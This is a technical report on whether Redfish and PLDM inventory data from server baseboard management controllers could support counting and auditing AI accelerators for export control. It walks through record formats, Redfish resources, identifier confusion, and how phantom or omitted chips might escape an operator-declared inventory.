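# Redfish and PLDM Inventory Records as a Basis for Counting AI Chips

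## Server management records and the problem of counting AI chips

Servers built for artificial intelligence contain, alongside their main processors, a small separate computer that keeps a list of the server's parts. The list includes the AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors made for AI computation, most often data-center graphics processing units (GPUs). For each chip, the list can give the model name, part number, serial number and the version of its built-in software. Data-center operators gather these lists into a database and use it to run their equipment. Lawmakers and researchers who want to track AI chips need much the same information, namely how many chips a company holds and where, so the lists are an obvious place to look.

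This section uses NVIDIA's DGX B300 server as an example. According to NVIDIA, it contains eight B300 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, two Intel processors, and fans, drives and network cards. NVIDIA also says the server weighs up to 168 kilograms and consumes 14.5 kilowatts. The GPUs sit on a tray that slides out on rails.

The operator needs to know what is in that case to find a failing GPU, order the right replacement and keep the built-in software up to date. An outside authority, such as an export-control office, wants to know only whether the eight chips that somebody declared to be in this data center are actually there.

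In the United States, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to the diversion of AI chips to China through gray markets. The bill would require "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination as one such mechanism, along with options such as location signals, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defense package,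 which Congress had not yet passed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. An inventory is in any case simpler than a location signal. Someone could take one by walking along the racks with a clipboard, or by querying the management computer in every server, which needs no new hardware.

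### Inside the server

The management computer, called the baseboard management controller (BMC), monitors and controls the server independently of the main processors and the operating system. On the DGX B300, it sits on a replaceable module and has its own network port. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the server cannot boot and only the BMC remains available.

An engineer who logs in to the BMC can read temperatures and fan speeds, switch the server on or off, download the event logs and install new software on the components. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* also describes three screens that matter for counting chips. One shows a system inventory, another identity data for the replaceable parts, and the third lists each GPU with its unique identifier, two version numbers and the number of memory pages it has taken out of use because of faults.

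Engineers call the identity data FRU data, after "field-replaceable unit", a part that a technician can swap on site. It usually consists of the model, part number and serial number. A replaceable unit may be a board that carries several chips, so the number of units may not match the number of chips.

Firmware is the software stored inside a device that makes its hardware work. A firmware inventory lists the firmware in a server, with the version that each component reports. In the DGX B300 example in NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a single request returns 66 firmware entries. The components that an operator can update include the BMC and each of the twelve power supplies.

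A serial number is supposed to stay with one part for life and distinguish it from otherwise identical parts. A firmware version changes with every update, and thousands of chips may share it, so it cannot be used to distinguish one B300 from another. It can show that a record is out of date or that a supposed B300 runs software meant for another model.

The BMC's network port normally connects to a separate management network. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* advises operators to restrict the BMC to an isolated, dedicated network, or at least to a firewalled section of a larger one. This separation matters because anyone who logs in to a BMC can turn the server off or replace its firmware. Equipment makers design for it. Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster B300 Front IO* (2025) describes a rack of four servers and 32 GPUs with a dedicated switch for management traffic, separate from the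 network the GPUs use to exchange data.

The same isolation keeps an inspector out. The operator decides who may connect to the management network and chooses the BMC's administrator password when it first starts the server, so an inspector would need the operator to grant access to the records at their source.

### From the chip to the registry

Three standards govern most of the path a record takes. All come from DMTF, a not-for-profit association of technology companies that publishes specifications for managing computer equipment.

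- The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) carries management messages between components inside the server, over whichever of several kinds of wiring connects them.
- The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) is a family of formats for the contents of those messages, so that a BMC can request inventory data or a temperature reading from parts by different makers in the same way.
- Redfish is a web interface through which software outside the server reads what the BMC has collected and sends it commands.

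According to DMTF's *Platform Management Communications Infrastructure (PMCI) Architecture White Paper* (2025), MCTP and PLDM handle communication "inside the box", while Redfish handles communication with the outside. Engineers from NVIDIA, Intel, Dell, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped to write the paper. The approach extends beyond NVIDIA's own servers. Cisco, for example, documents BMC inventory, Redfish discovery and firmware inventory for its own GPU server. However, records can still differ between servers that use the same standard. DMTF published version 1.23.1 of the Redfish specification in January 2026, while NVIDIA's documentation for the DGX B300 refers to version 1.7.0 and to a 2019 edition of the data definitions.

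The manufacturer stores an accelerator's serial number in memory on the accelerator or its board. To read it, the BMC sends a request across an internal bus, and the accelerator returns the number in a PLDM message carried over MCTP. DMTF calls the accelerator a "managed device", which responds to requests about itself, and the BMC a "management controller", which collects the responses from many such devices and makes them available to other software. Some servers have another controller on the GPU board, which also relays the number.

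The BMC publishes the result through Redfish as a small text document at a fixed web address. Fleet software, which operators use to manage many servers at once, logs in over the management network and fetches it. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how one such program, which manages power consumption, does this. The program sends a username and password to the BMC and receives a token for later requests. On a DGX B200, the model before the B300, it then requests the list of processors and receives ten links, eight for GPUs and two for ordinary processors. It follows a link to read the details of that part, and it checks the BMC's firmware version to confirm that the features it needs are available. An inventory program would follow the same steps and save the results in a database.

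Within the company, the record goes no further than this database. Outsiders can see it only if the operator sends them an extract or gives them access. A chip registry is a record, kept by an authority or a manufacturer, of which chips exist, who holds them and where their holders declare them to be. An operator's declared inventory is the list of chips it tells a registry or an auditor it holds.

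From the accelerator to the extract, then, the record passes through equipment that belongs to the operator. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, on the company's ready-made clusters of DGX servers, states that the customer owns the hardware and is responsible for the cluster infrastructure. Nor does the record usually bear a cryptographic signature by which an outsider could check who produced it and whether anyone changed it on the way. (Accelerators can produce signed statements about themselves, a practice called attestation, but that is a separate procedure from the ordinary inventory.)

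### How good the record has to be

An operator that manages its own fleet has no reason to deceive itself. It wants to know which server holds a faulty GPU and which machines run outdated firmware. If one record in a few hundred is out of date, a technician makes a wasted trip and corrects the entry. Ordinary records are good enough for this work, which is why operators collect them.

Even if everyone who reports to it is honest, a registry of AI chips has to follow each chip for years and through several owners. The identifiers must be unique, people and programs must copy them exactly, and someone must report each sale and move. If one company enters the serial numbers of its chips and another enters those of the boards that carry them, the registry cannot add the two lists together, even though both companies reported honestly. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, evaluated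 a possible American requirement to register high-end AI chips and report their transfer. The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) covered a paper, led by three Cambridge University institutes with OpenAI and the GovAI research community, that proposed tags on chips and a global registry of their locations.

An audit has to allow for the possibility that the operator is lying. A list that comes from the operator's own BMCs through the operator's own database may be accurate, but it is still the operator's claim, so the auditor has to ask how hard it would have been to fake. Rehman raises a similar worry about physical inspections, arguing that they must come at random or at very short notice because the operator could otherwise move incriminating items off the site before the inspectors arrive. Changing a database entry is easier than removing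 a server, because it doesn't require a truck or people to load it.

### Phantom chips and omitted chips

A declared inventory can list chips that are not at the declared site, called phantom chips, or leave out chips that are there, called omitted chips.

NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations describes a cluster of 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs. Suppose an operator declares such a cluster at one site, then sells one server to a buyer whom the export rules exclude and leaves that server's eight entries in the database. The inventory still lists 1,024 chips, but the building holds 1,016, so eight of the listed chips are phantom chips.

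Suppose instead that the operator keeps all 128 servers and acquires another one without paperwork, installs it in a back room, and never connects its BMC to the management network. The building now holds 1,032 chips, but the inventory lists 1,024. The eight in the back room are omitted chips, and the records of the other 128 servers can be completely correct and still contain no sign of them.

If the operator does both, the inventory lists 1,024 chips and the building holds 1,024, but the inventory is wrong about sixteen of them. An auditor who compares only the totals will miss this, so the audit has to check each chip's serial number against the inventory.

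Phantoms are in principle easier to expose than omitted chips. An auditor can pick an entry from the list and ask the operator to produce the chip, or to have the chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. An omitted chip has no entry to pick, so even proof that all 1,024 listed chips are genuine would not reveal the server in the back room. To find it, the auditor has to search the building or use information that the operator does not control, such as the manufacturer's sales records. Phantoms matter more if the authority is worried about smuggling out of a declared site, because the smuggled chips stay on the list. If it is worried that an operator is hiding how much computing power it has, omissions are the greater concern.

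Both errors can also happen without wrongdoing. A server goes back to the factory for repair and nobody updates the database, or a new one sits in the hall for a week before anyone connects it. An auditor who finds eight chips missing therefore does not yet know whether the cause is a crime or an administrative delay.

The records already exist and are easy to collect. A program that can reach 128 BMCs can list 1,024 chips. The remaining question is what the records prove to someone who does not trust the operator.

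## How an accelerator reports its identity inside the server

An inventory record starts when the server's BMC requests identity data from a component. DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for FRU Data Specification* (2025), also known as DSP0257, defines the standard format for this exchange. It covers all kinds of replaceable parts, including network cards, storage drives and motherboards. NVIDIA's GPUs can instead report their identity in NVIDIA's own messages. These return much the same fields, but the standard makes it easier to see what a record contains and lacks.

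### Finding the device

The BMC can send a PLDM request only to a component that has an address. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* describes how the BMC assigns these addresses. Blocker, Bodner and other engineers at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google wrote this version 0.5 draft for the Open Compute Project (OCP), in which data-center operators and equipment makers share hardware designs. When the server receives power or the BMC restarts, the BMC searches its buses and gives each component it finds a number, called an endpoint ID, as its address. If a component acts as a bridge to others, the BMC gives it a block of endpoint IDs to distribute to them. An accelerator card must be ready within 60 seconds of power-on, and the search typically ends before the operating system has started.

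PLDM records can therefore come only from components that the BMC found in this search, or from parts that those components report on. The BMC next sends a GetPLDMCommands request, and the component returns a list of the commands it supports. From that list, the BMC can tell which of three methods will work for reading identity data:

- A record table returns many fields in one transfer. DMTF introduced it in version 1.0 of the standard in 2011.
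- A data item is a single value, such as a serial number, which the BMC reads with the command ReadFRUDataItem.
- A FRU file contains a group of values, for example as text in the common JSON format. The BMC locates it with FindFRUFiles, then opens, reads and closes it much as a computer handles a file on a disk.

DMTF added data items and files in version 2.0.0, published in May 2025. The standard also has commands for writing tables and data items.

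### The record in bytes

To read a whole table, the BMC can first request its metadata, which include the table's length, the number of records and a checksum. It then sends GetFRURecordTable. If the table doesn't fit into one message, the component splits it across several and the BMC joins the pieces. If the transfer fails before it finishes, the BMC must discard what it has received.

Each record begins with five bytes: two for the record set's identifier, and one each for the record type, the number of fields and the text encoding. The fields follow, and each consists of a type, a length and a value. The type is a number that DMTF has assigned to a kind of information, such as 3 for a part number and 4 for a serial number. The length is the number of bytes in the value, so a program can skip a field whose type it doesn't recognize.

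DMTF gives a sample record in record set 1030 with the part number "123456" and the serial number "SN12345". Its bytes in hexadecimal are:

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 06 04 | Record set 1030 |
| 3 | 01 | Record type: general |
| 4 | 02 | Number of fields: two |
| 5 | 01 | Text encoding: ASCII |
| 6 | 03 | Field type: part number |
| 7 | 06 | Length: six bytes |
| 8–13 | 31 32 33 34 35 36 | "123456" |
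| 14 | 04 | Field type: serial number |
| 15 | 07 | Length: seven bytes |
| 16–22 | 53 4E 31 32 33 34 35 | "SN12345" |
| 23–24 | 00 00 | Padding |
| 25–28 | (calculated) | Checksum |

The number 1030 is 0406 in hexadecimal, and its two bytes appear in reverse because DMTF's format puts the least significant byte first. The record takes 22 bytes: five for the header, eight for the part-number field and nine for the serial-number field. The component adds two zero bytes to make the length a multiple of four, then appends a four-byte checksum, for a total of 28 bytes. The checksum is a CRC-32, also used in Ethernet. It catches accidental damage in transit, but anyone who changes the serial number can also calculate a new checksum.

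This record belongs to a sample table that also contains record set 2040, which has another part number and serial number and some manufacturer-specific data. The full table is 63 bytes long, or 68 with padding and checksum. To get only the serial numbers, a BMC can send GetFRURecordByOption with a 32-bit selector made up of 16 bits for the record set, eight for the record type and eight for the field type. A zero in any of the three parts matches every value. The hexadecimal selector 00000104 therefore selects field type 4 in the general records of every record set, and the reply contains "SN12345" and "SN34567" in 32 bytes.

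With ReadFRUDataItem, the BMC sends a record set number and the item code 00010004, which stands for the serial number. The component replies with a success code, a two-byte length and the text, for a total of ten bytes if the serial number is "SN12345". This reply has no checksum field.

### What the record must contain

Version 2.0.0 requires support for five fields in the general record: model, part number, serial number, manufacturer and manufacture date. Eleven others are optional, including a version, a description and an asset tag. The sample record above has only two of the five required fields. DMTF labels the example "informative", so it doesn't change the rules, but a programmer who copied it would produce an incomplete record.

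Under this standard, a serial number is a text string. DMTF doesn't prescribe a format or require serial numbers to be unique, so manufacturers decide both. A general record also has no field for the number of chips on the part. Another PLDM standard, for monitoring and control, can provide that information. Blocker and colleagues describe how an accelerator card uses it to list its contents, for example two GPUs, the link between them and a management controller. Each entry has a type number (135 for a GPU, which counts as a processor) and an instance number. An inventory program could combine this list with the identity record to distinguish a card with one GPU from a card with two.

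One component may also report for several parts. DMTF's example is a network card with two optical modules in its ports. The BMC reads all three serial numbers through the card, which keeps its own data in record set 1 and the modules' data in record sets 2 and 3. Zero is easy to misuse as a record set number because it means "all record sets" in GetFRURecordByOption but "the card's own record set" in ReadFRUDataItem. A program that used zero with ReadFRUDataItem would find the card and miss both modules. The same mistake on an accelerator card whose controller reports for several GPUs would leave GPUs out of the inventory.

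Version 2.0.0 is not backward-compatible with the 1.x versions. The record layout is the same, but DMTF changed the procedure for sending the table in pieces, and the table commands now follow the general PLDM rules for long transfers. A BMC that must read both older and newer parts needs software for both procedures.

### Where the data are stored

DSP0257 defines the messages and leaves storage to the manufacturer. A companion standard, DMTF's *Field Replaceable Unit (FRU) Data Specification* (DSP0220, 2025), adds a storage layout for parts whose memory the BMC can read directly. That memory may be an EEPROM, a small memory chip that keeps its contents without power, or a device that imitates one.

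Makers of parts that use PLDM have more freedom. According to DMTF, they may store the data in any form or have the device generate it on request, as long as the reply has the right structure. DSP0220 provides a flag that marks a FRU file as dynamically generated, and such a file has no stored checksum. The reply to an ordinary table request has no such flag, so someone who sees only "SN12345" in that reply cannot tell whether the value came from a memory chip programmed at the factory or from firmware.

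OCP's draft, by Blocker and colleagues, requires every accelerator card to have a dedicated memory chip (EEPROM) with at least 512 bytes and preferably 4 kilobytes. The chip's data must follow the format of the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), an older standard for managing servers. DSP0220 defines an extra IPMI entry that points to data in DMTF's newer format, so one chip can hold data in both formats.

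The IPMI format has separate areas for the board and the finished product, and OCP's draft requires a valid serial number in each. So one card can have two valid serial numbers, along with a board part number and a product part or model number. A registry would have to specify which serial number to report. DMTF requires the manufacture date, but OCP's draft makes it optional.

Neither number necessarily identifies the GPU chip itself. If a repair center replaced the GPU on a board, the EEPROM would keep the old numbers until someone rewrote them.

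### Firmware versions

Firmware has its own standard, PLDM for Firmware Update (DSP0267). DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0267* lists five versions, from 1.0.0 in November 2016 to 1.3.0 in December 2023. The standard exists mainly so that a BMC can install new firmware, but the BMC must first identify the device and the firmware it already has. The contents list of DMTF's *DSP0267 1.3.0* puts two queries for this purpose, QueryDeviceIdentifiers and GetFirmwareParameters, under "Inventory Commands".

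QueryDeviceIdentifiers returns a set of descriptors, which the BMC compares with those in an update package to check that the package fits the device. Code from OpenBMC, an open-source BMC software project, shows the layout. The reply begins with a one-byte success code, a four-byte total length for the descriptors and a one-byte count of them. Each descriptor then has a two-byte type, a two-byte length and at least one byte of data. Typical descriptors are numbers that identify the manufacturer and the model. Eight identical GPUs may therefore return identical descriptors, so this query is not a substitute for a serial number.

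The GetFirmwareParameters request contains no data beyond the command itself. The device replies with a list of its firmware components and up to two versions for each: the active version, which is in use, and the pending version, which the device has stored but not yet started to use.

A device can have both an active and a pending firmware version because an update takes several steps. Google's published copy of OpenBMC's command-line tool lists seven device states: idle, learn components, ready for transfer, download, verify, apply and activate. Even after activation begins, the new firmware may not run until a restart. Suppose an operator installs version 2 on a GPU running version 1 during a long computation, and postpones the restart for a week. The correct record for that week is version 1 active and version 2 pending. An inventory program that saved only the pending version would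 list firmware that the GPU was not running.

The active version is also only a label that the device's firmware supplies about itself. Someone could modify the firmware without changing the label. A measurement, by contrast, is a cryptographic hash of the code, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes. A version query returns no hash or signature, but OCP's draft requires accelerators to support signed measurements through a separate standard, SPDM.

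### NVIDIA's own messages

Manufacturers often need to report things for which PLDM has no format. For these cases, OCP's draft provides a vendor-defined message that travels over MCTP. The message starts with a number that marks it as vendor-defined, followed by the manufacturer's identification number, a message type and data whose meaning the manufacturer decides. The draft is inconsistent about the request flag, since a value of 1 marks a request in one list and a response in another. OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu*, a code change that added communication with NVIDIA GPUs, describes NVIDIA's protocol as an extension of the OCP specification.

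The BMC reads a GPU's identity by sending it a Get Inventory Information command with a property number. In code that Google publishes, property 0 is the board part number, 1 the serial number, 2 the marketing name, 3 the device part number and 4 the FRU part number. Other numbers stand for the memory's maker, part number and capacity. A GPU can therefore have three part numbers, so anyone listing GPUs by "part number" has to specify which one they mean.

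In June 2025, Rohit Pai, an NVIDIA engineer, added a GPU inventory entry to OpenBMC. In his test output, the entry's only property was its type, "GPU". On July 1 he added the part number and serial number. He tested this on a GB200, an NVIDIA product that combines GPUs with an NVIDIA CPU. OpenBMC's change log lists part number 699-2G153-0210-TS1 and serial number 1330325220002 for the first GPU. If the GPU does not respond, the software retries up to three times.

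This is a developer's test on one machine, but it is direct evidence that the BMC software reads the serial number from the GPU over the bus rather than from a list the operator typed in. The log does not show where the GPU stores the number. Pai later added the model and revision in *Nvidia-Gpu*. By February 2026, OpenBMC developers had also added technical properties such as the GPU's boost clock frequency.

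Some fields in a GPU's inventory record don't come from the GPU. In OpenBMC's code, the BMC's software adds the manufacturer to each GPU's entry as the fixed text "NVIDIA". With PLDM, the device would supply this field itself. The serial number does come from the GPU, but the finished record doesn't show that the two fields have different sources.

NVIDIA has another program for the same work, the Nvidia System Management Daemon, which runs in the background. Google has a copy in its *nsmd* repository and publishes a configuration file that serves as a template for each GPU's entry. The program fills in the part number, serial number and model, while the manufacturer is again the fixed text "NVIDIA".

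The template also marks the GPU as an embedded part that is not field-replaceable. It assigns each GPU to a processor module by dividing the GPU's number by two, so GPUs 0 and 1 belong to module 0 and GPUs 2 and 3 to module 1. If a technician replaces a whole module because one of its GPUs has failed, they also remove the module's healthy GPU, and the next inventory will have two new serial numbers after a single repair.

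Software versions can take the same route. According to OpenBMC's log, in December 2025 another NVIDIA engineer, Harshit Aghera, had the BMC read the GPU driver's version with a vendor-defined message and add it to the software inventory. A driver is the software that the server's operating system uses to control the GPU, so this entry does not give the GPU's firmware version. NVIDIA's GPUs appear to use the DMTF standard for firmware. AMI, which sells BMC software, lists firmware updates through PLDM Type 5, DMTF's number for PLDM for Firmware Update, among the features of its product for NVIDIA GPUs. The list also includes SMBPBI, an NVIDIA message interface. A BMC may therefore need several protocols to complete the record of one GPU.

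### Other accelerators and the versions in use

On a board that carries many GPUs, which OCP calls a universal baseboard, the server's BMC may not exchange any of these identity messages with the GPUs. In DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases*, the server's BMC uses Redfish to manage a separate accelerator management controller on the board. The BMC then receives the serial numbers from that controller instead of directly from the GPUs. Raineri and Ramachandran (2025) explain in *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* that the server's BMC merges the board's Redfish data into its own. They also announced a new group to standardize Redfish management for servers with GPUs, which will build on the work of OCP's earlier GPU management group.

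AMD's published material only partly explains how its accelerators report their identity. The cards covered by AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* support both PLDM over MCTP and a protocol of AMD's own. But Alveo is a line of specialized accelerator cards. The specification does not cover AMD's Instinct products, the counterparts to NVIDIA's large data-center GPUs, so it does not show which messages Instinct products use. The example in Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3*, Intel's accelerator, has a board serial number and the model "NA". Outside AI computing, Broadcom's Emulex adapters, which connect servers to storage networks, report their vendor, model and serial number through PLDM for FRU Data.

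Requirements and program code give some idea of which PLDM versions are in use. The table compares recent DMTF versions with the minimum versions in OCP's draft.

| PLDM standard | Recent DMTF version | Minimum in OCP's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Base (DSP0240) | 1.2 | 1.1.0 |
| Monitoring and control (DSP0248) | 1.3 | 1.2.2 |
| Firmware update (DSP0267) | 1.3.0, December 2023 | 1.2.0 |
| FRU data (DSP0257) | 2.0.0, May 2025 | None listed |

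Devices don't necessarily meet the minimum versions set in the draft. The draft itself bases its monitoring advice on version 1.1.0 of DSP0248, although it sets a minimum of 1.2.2. Some working software also follows older versions. In *fw_update*, Wang used version 1.1.0 of DSP0267, which dates from 2019, for OpenBMC's code that reads the firmware versions of devices behind another device.

Version 2.0.0 of PLDM for FRU Data is probably rare in installed accelerators. A GPU that left the factory before May 2025 can follow the published version only if its maker has since updated the firmware. OCP's draft names MCTP and PLDM as the protocols for inventory, but specifies the IPMI data in the EEPROM for a card's basic identity. Depending on the accelerator, the BMC's software may take the serial number from a memory chip, a PLDM record, a vendor-defined message or another controller's Redfish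 data. It has to convert the result to a common format before fleet software can use it.

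## How Redfish presents accelerators and firmware

After the BMC reads an accelerator's identity, through PLDM or the manufacturer's own messages, it publishes the data through Redfish. Each Redfish document, known as a resource, describes one part or group of parts and has its own path on the BMC. Its fields have standard names, such as SerialNumber. But one GPU can appear in several resources, and manufacturers differ in which resources they use, so a program that counts GPUs has to recognize when entries describe the same GPU.

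### The resource tree

Every Redfish path begins at the service root, /redfish/v1, which links to the main branches. In Cisco's guide to its eight-GPU B300 server, the Systems branch contains computers with their processors and memory, and Chassis contains enclosures and boards. Managers contains the BMC and similar controllers, and UpdateService handles firmware.

A GPU can appear in five places:

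- A Processor resource, normally under Systems, describes the GPU as a computing device. Its ProcessorType field usually contains "GPU".
- A PCIeDevice resource describes it as a device on PCI Express, the connection between a server's main processors and its add-on hardware.
- A Chassis resource describes the physical module.
- An Assembly resource, under Chassis, contains the FRU data of the module and its boards.
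- Entries under UpdateService/FirmwareInventory give the versions of its firmware.

A program that added up the entries from all five would count each GPU several times. To prevent this, a Processor resource can link to the PCIeDevice, Chassis and Assembly resources for the same GPU. DMTF added the reverse link, from PCIeDevice to Processor, later, in version 1.12 of the PCIeDevice definition.

### Fields that matter for a count

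DMTF publishes the definition of each resource as a schema, a file that lists the permitted fields and marks the required ones. The 2026 schema for Processor, version 1.23.0, requires only four fields: the resource's path, its type, an Id and a Name. Every field that an accountant of chips would want is optional:

| Field | Content | May be null (explicitly empty) |
|---|---|---|
| SerialNumber | Number that the manufacturer gave this processor | Yes |
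| PartNumber | Manufacturer's number for the product variant | Yes |
| Model | Product model | Yes |
| UUID | Universally unique identifier for this processor | Yes |
| FirmwareVersion | Version label from the manufacturer | No |
| Location | Position of the part | No |
| Status | Availability and health | No |

A server can follow the standard and still list GPUs without their serial numbers. DMTF added SerialNumber, PartNumber and FirmwareVersion to the Processor schema only in version 1.7, and older servers may use an earlier version. A BMC that follows an earlier version has to put the serial number elsewhere, such as in the Assembly resource or in a section that Redfish reserves for manufacturers' own fields.

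Redfish's rules for GPUs may become stricter. In a presentation on GPU management, DMTF proposes sorting Redfish resources and properties into required, recommended and optional, based on the needs of the largest data-center operators. If the serial number were listed as required, buyers could insist on it when they order servers.

A Processor resource can describe an empty socket, in which case the State value in its Status field is "Absent". If a technician removes one of eight GPUs, the list may still have eight entries, so a program that counts entries without reading their State would overcount by one. DMTF also allows a PCIeDevice of the type "Simulated", which is not physically present. Health is a separate value within Status. A GPU with critical health may be useless for computation, but it is still on site and belongs in the inventory.

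Location usually means a position inside a server or rack. The GPU example in a guide from NVIDIA (2023) gives only "Embedded", while Intel's example for its Gaudi 3 accelerator gives slot number 27. OpenBMC's code for NVIDIA GPUs lists a rack identifier, a slot number and a node index. An operator's technician can find the right machine from these three values, but an outsider would first need to know where the rack is.

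### A query for eight GPUs

Suppose an inventory program has logged in to the BMC of an eight-GPU server with the layout that Cisco and NVIDIA describe for the B300. It could collect the GPUs as follows:

1. It requests /redfish/v1/Systems and receives two links, DGX for the main computer and HGX_Baseboard_0 for the board that carries the GPUs.
2. It requests both systems and looks for their lists of processors. It ignores the summary counts. In Cisco's sample output, the summary for DGX is 2, which refers to the ordinary processors (CPUs), and the summary for the GPU board is null. Cisco advises users to count accelerators from the GPU resources instead.
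3. It requests both lists and receives two links to CPUs and eight to GPUs. If a list has a field named Members@odata.nextLink, the program also requests the next page. NVIDIA's B300 server returns some long lists, such as sensors, 75 entries at a time.
4. It requests each processor and keeps those with the type "GPU" and a State other than "Absent".
5. If a GPU's entry has no serial number, the program follows the Chassis link and looks in the Assembly resource.

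If step 5 is unnecessary, this takes 15 requests after login: one for the list of systems, two for the systems, two for the lists of processors and ten for the processors. A shortened reply for the first GPU might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "@odata.id": "/redfish/v1/Systems/HGX_Baseboard_0/Processors/GPU_SXM_1",
  "@odata.type": "#Processor.v1_23_0.Processor",
  "Id": "GPU_SXM_1",
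  "Name": "GPU 1",
  "ProcessorType": "GPU",
  "PartNumber": "EX-100-A",
  "SerialNumber": "EX000101",
  "FirmwareVersion": "2.1",
  "Status": { "State": "Enabled", "Health": "OK" },
  "Links": {
    "Chassis": { "@odata.id": "/redfish/v1/Chassis/GPU_SXM_1" }
  }
}
```

The program saves one row for each GPU:

| Id | Serial number | Part number | Firmware | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU_SXM_1 | EX000101 | EX-100-A | 2.1 | Enabled |
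| GPU_SXM_2 | EX000102 | EX-100-A | 2.1 | Enabled |
| GPU_SXM_3 | EX000103 | EX-100-A | 2.1 | Enabled |
| GPU_SXM_4 | EX000104 | EX-100-A | 2.1 | Enabled |
| GPU_SXM_5 | EX000977 | EX-100-A | 2.0 | Enabled |
| GPU_SXM_6 | EX000106 | EX-100-A | 2.1 | Enabled |
| GPU_SXM_7 | EX000107 | EX-100-A | 2.1 | Enabled |
| GPU_SXM_8 | EX000108 | EX-100-A | 2.1 | Enabled |

In this example, a technician has replaced the fifth GPU with a spare that has older firmware. The Id is still GPU_SXM_5 because it names a position in the server, and every server of this model has a GPU_SXM_5. The program must therefore identify the GPU by its serial number and save the Id only to record where the GPU was. NVIDIA numbers the GPUs from 1 to 8 in these paths but from 0 to 7 in its power measurements, so "GPU 1" may refer to either of two chips in the same server.

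### Serial numbers, UUIDs and labels

NVIDIA's guide describes several ways to find a GPU's serial number. NVIDIA states that it prints the number on every GPU, on a label that also has a bar code, though the label's position varies. A person with access to the operating system can run NVIDIA's program nvidia-smi, which gets the number through the GPU's driver. The guide also covers Redfish and the BMC web pages of Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers. According to NVIDIA, some BMCs cannot list a GPU's serial number and some servers have no BMC.

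The guide uses Redfish's Assembly resource and gives two sample replies. The reply for the GPU baseboard has separate entries for the board, the finished product and the chassis. Its board part number is 699-24584-0000-400 and its product part number is 935-22887-2500-000. The reply for the first GPU has two entries. The entry for the GPU device gives the part number 1091.891.A2 and a serial number, and the entry for the board it sits on gives the part number 900-21228-3850-100 but no serial number.

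In these samples, the baseboard and the GPU have the same serial number, 0321719078904. This is probably placeholder data, since they are different parts. If a real server returned such replies, a program that removed duplicates by serial number would treat the GPU and baseboard as one item.

An inventory can contain five identifiers that are easy to confuse:

| Identifier | What it identifies | Where to find it |
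|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number | One GPU or GPU module | Processor, or the GPU's Assembly |
| Baseboard serial number | The board that carries several GPUs | The baseboard's Assembly |
| Server serial number | The complete server | Usually the resource for the whole system or chassis |
| UUID | One processor, in a standard format | Processor |
| Number on a label | The part that the manufacturer labeled | On the hardware |

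In Intel's Gaudi 3 example, the processor and its board have different serial numbers. The Assembly entry lists AM27043696 for the board, while the Processor entry lists HL3090A0. An auditor who read the board's number from the hardware would not find it in a list of processor serial numbers, even if both numbers were correct.

The same Gaudi 3 entry has a UUID of 55325739-3937-3133-3039-303300000000. Read as ASCII text, the first twelve bytes are "U2W997130903", and the rest are zeros, so Intel seems to have built the UUID from another of its own numbers. DMTF tells programmers to treat the whole UUID as an identifier and not to interpret its parts, so a collector should copy it unchanged. The collector also needs another identifier, because not every manufacturer's example includes a UUID.

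Operators can also record their own number, such as one from a company property sticker, in the AssetTag field of a PCIeDevice. DMTF defines this field as "user-assigned", and software can overwrite it through Redfish. The SerialNumber field of a Processor, by contrast, is read-only through Redfish.

### Chips, packages, modules and servers

In the narrow sense, a chip is a single piece of silicon, also called a die. A package is the housing that holds one or more dies, often with memory beside them. A module is a small board that holds a package and supporting electronics and plugs into a larger board.

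The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification* (2022) defines a common module shape and a matching baseboard, so accelerators from different makers can fit compatible designs. Gaudi 3 uses such modules. Intel gives each module one Processor entry with one serial number, but the entry has temperature readings for die 0 and die 1. For eight modules, a registry that counts modules would therefore record eight items, while a rule about dies would cover sixteen.

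Overcounting is also possible. Intel gives the cores inside each Gaudi 3 accelerator their own Processor resources, listed under SubProcessors with the type "Core". A program that counted every Processor resource it could reach would count these cores as additional accelerators.

The cluster of 128 servers from the earlier example shows how much the choice of unit matters. If every server has two CPUs and the B300 layout, the totals are:

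| What the program counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Servers | 128 |
| GPU baseboards | 128 |
| Entries under Systems | 256 |
| GPUs | 1,024 |
| GPUs and CPUs | 1,280 |
| Dies, if each GPU has two | 2,048 |

Systems has 256 entries because each server lists its main computer and its GPU baseboard separately. Multiplying the number of baseboards by eight gives the right number of GPUs only if every baseboard is full. A declaration of "128 units" could mean 128 GPUs or 1,024, so a declaration form would have to name the unit and ask for one serial number per unit.

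### What part numbers and firmware versions add

An authority also needs to know which GPU model each serial number belongs to. The part number can identify the model if the authority has the manufacturer's list of part numbers and products. NVIDIA's guide, for example, covers both the H100 and the H800. If export rules treat two variants differently, the part number could indicate the right classification, but the authority would still have to check the rules in force.

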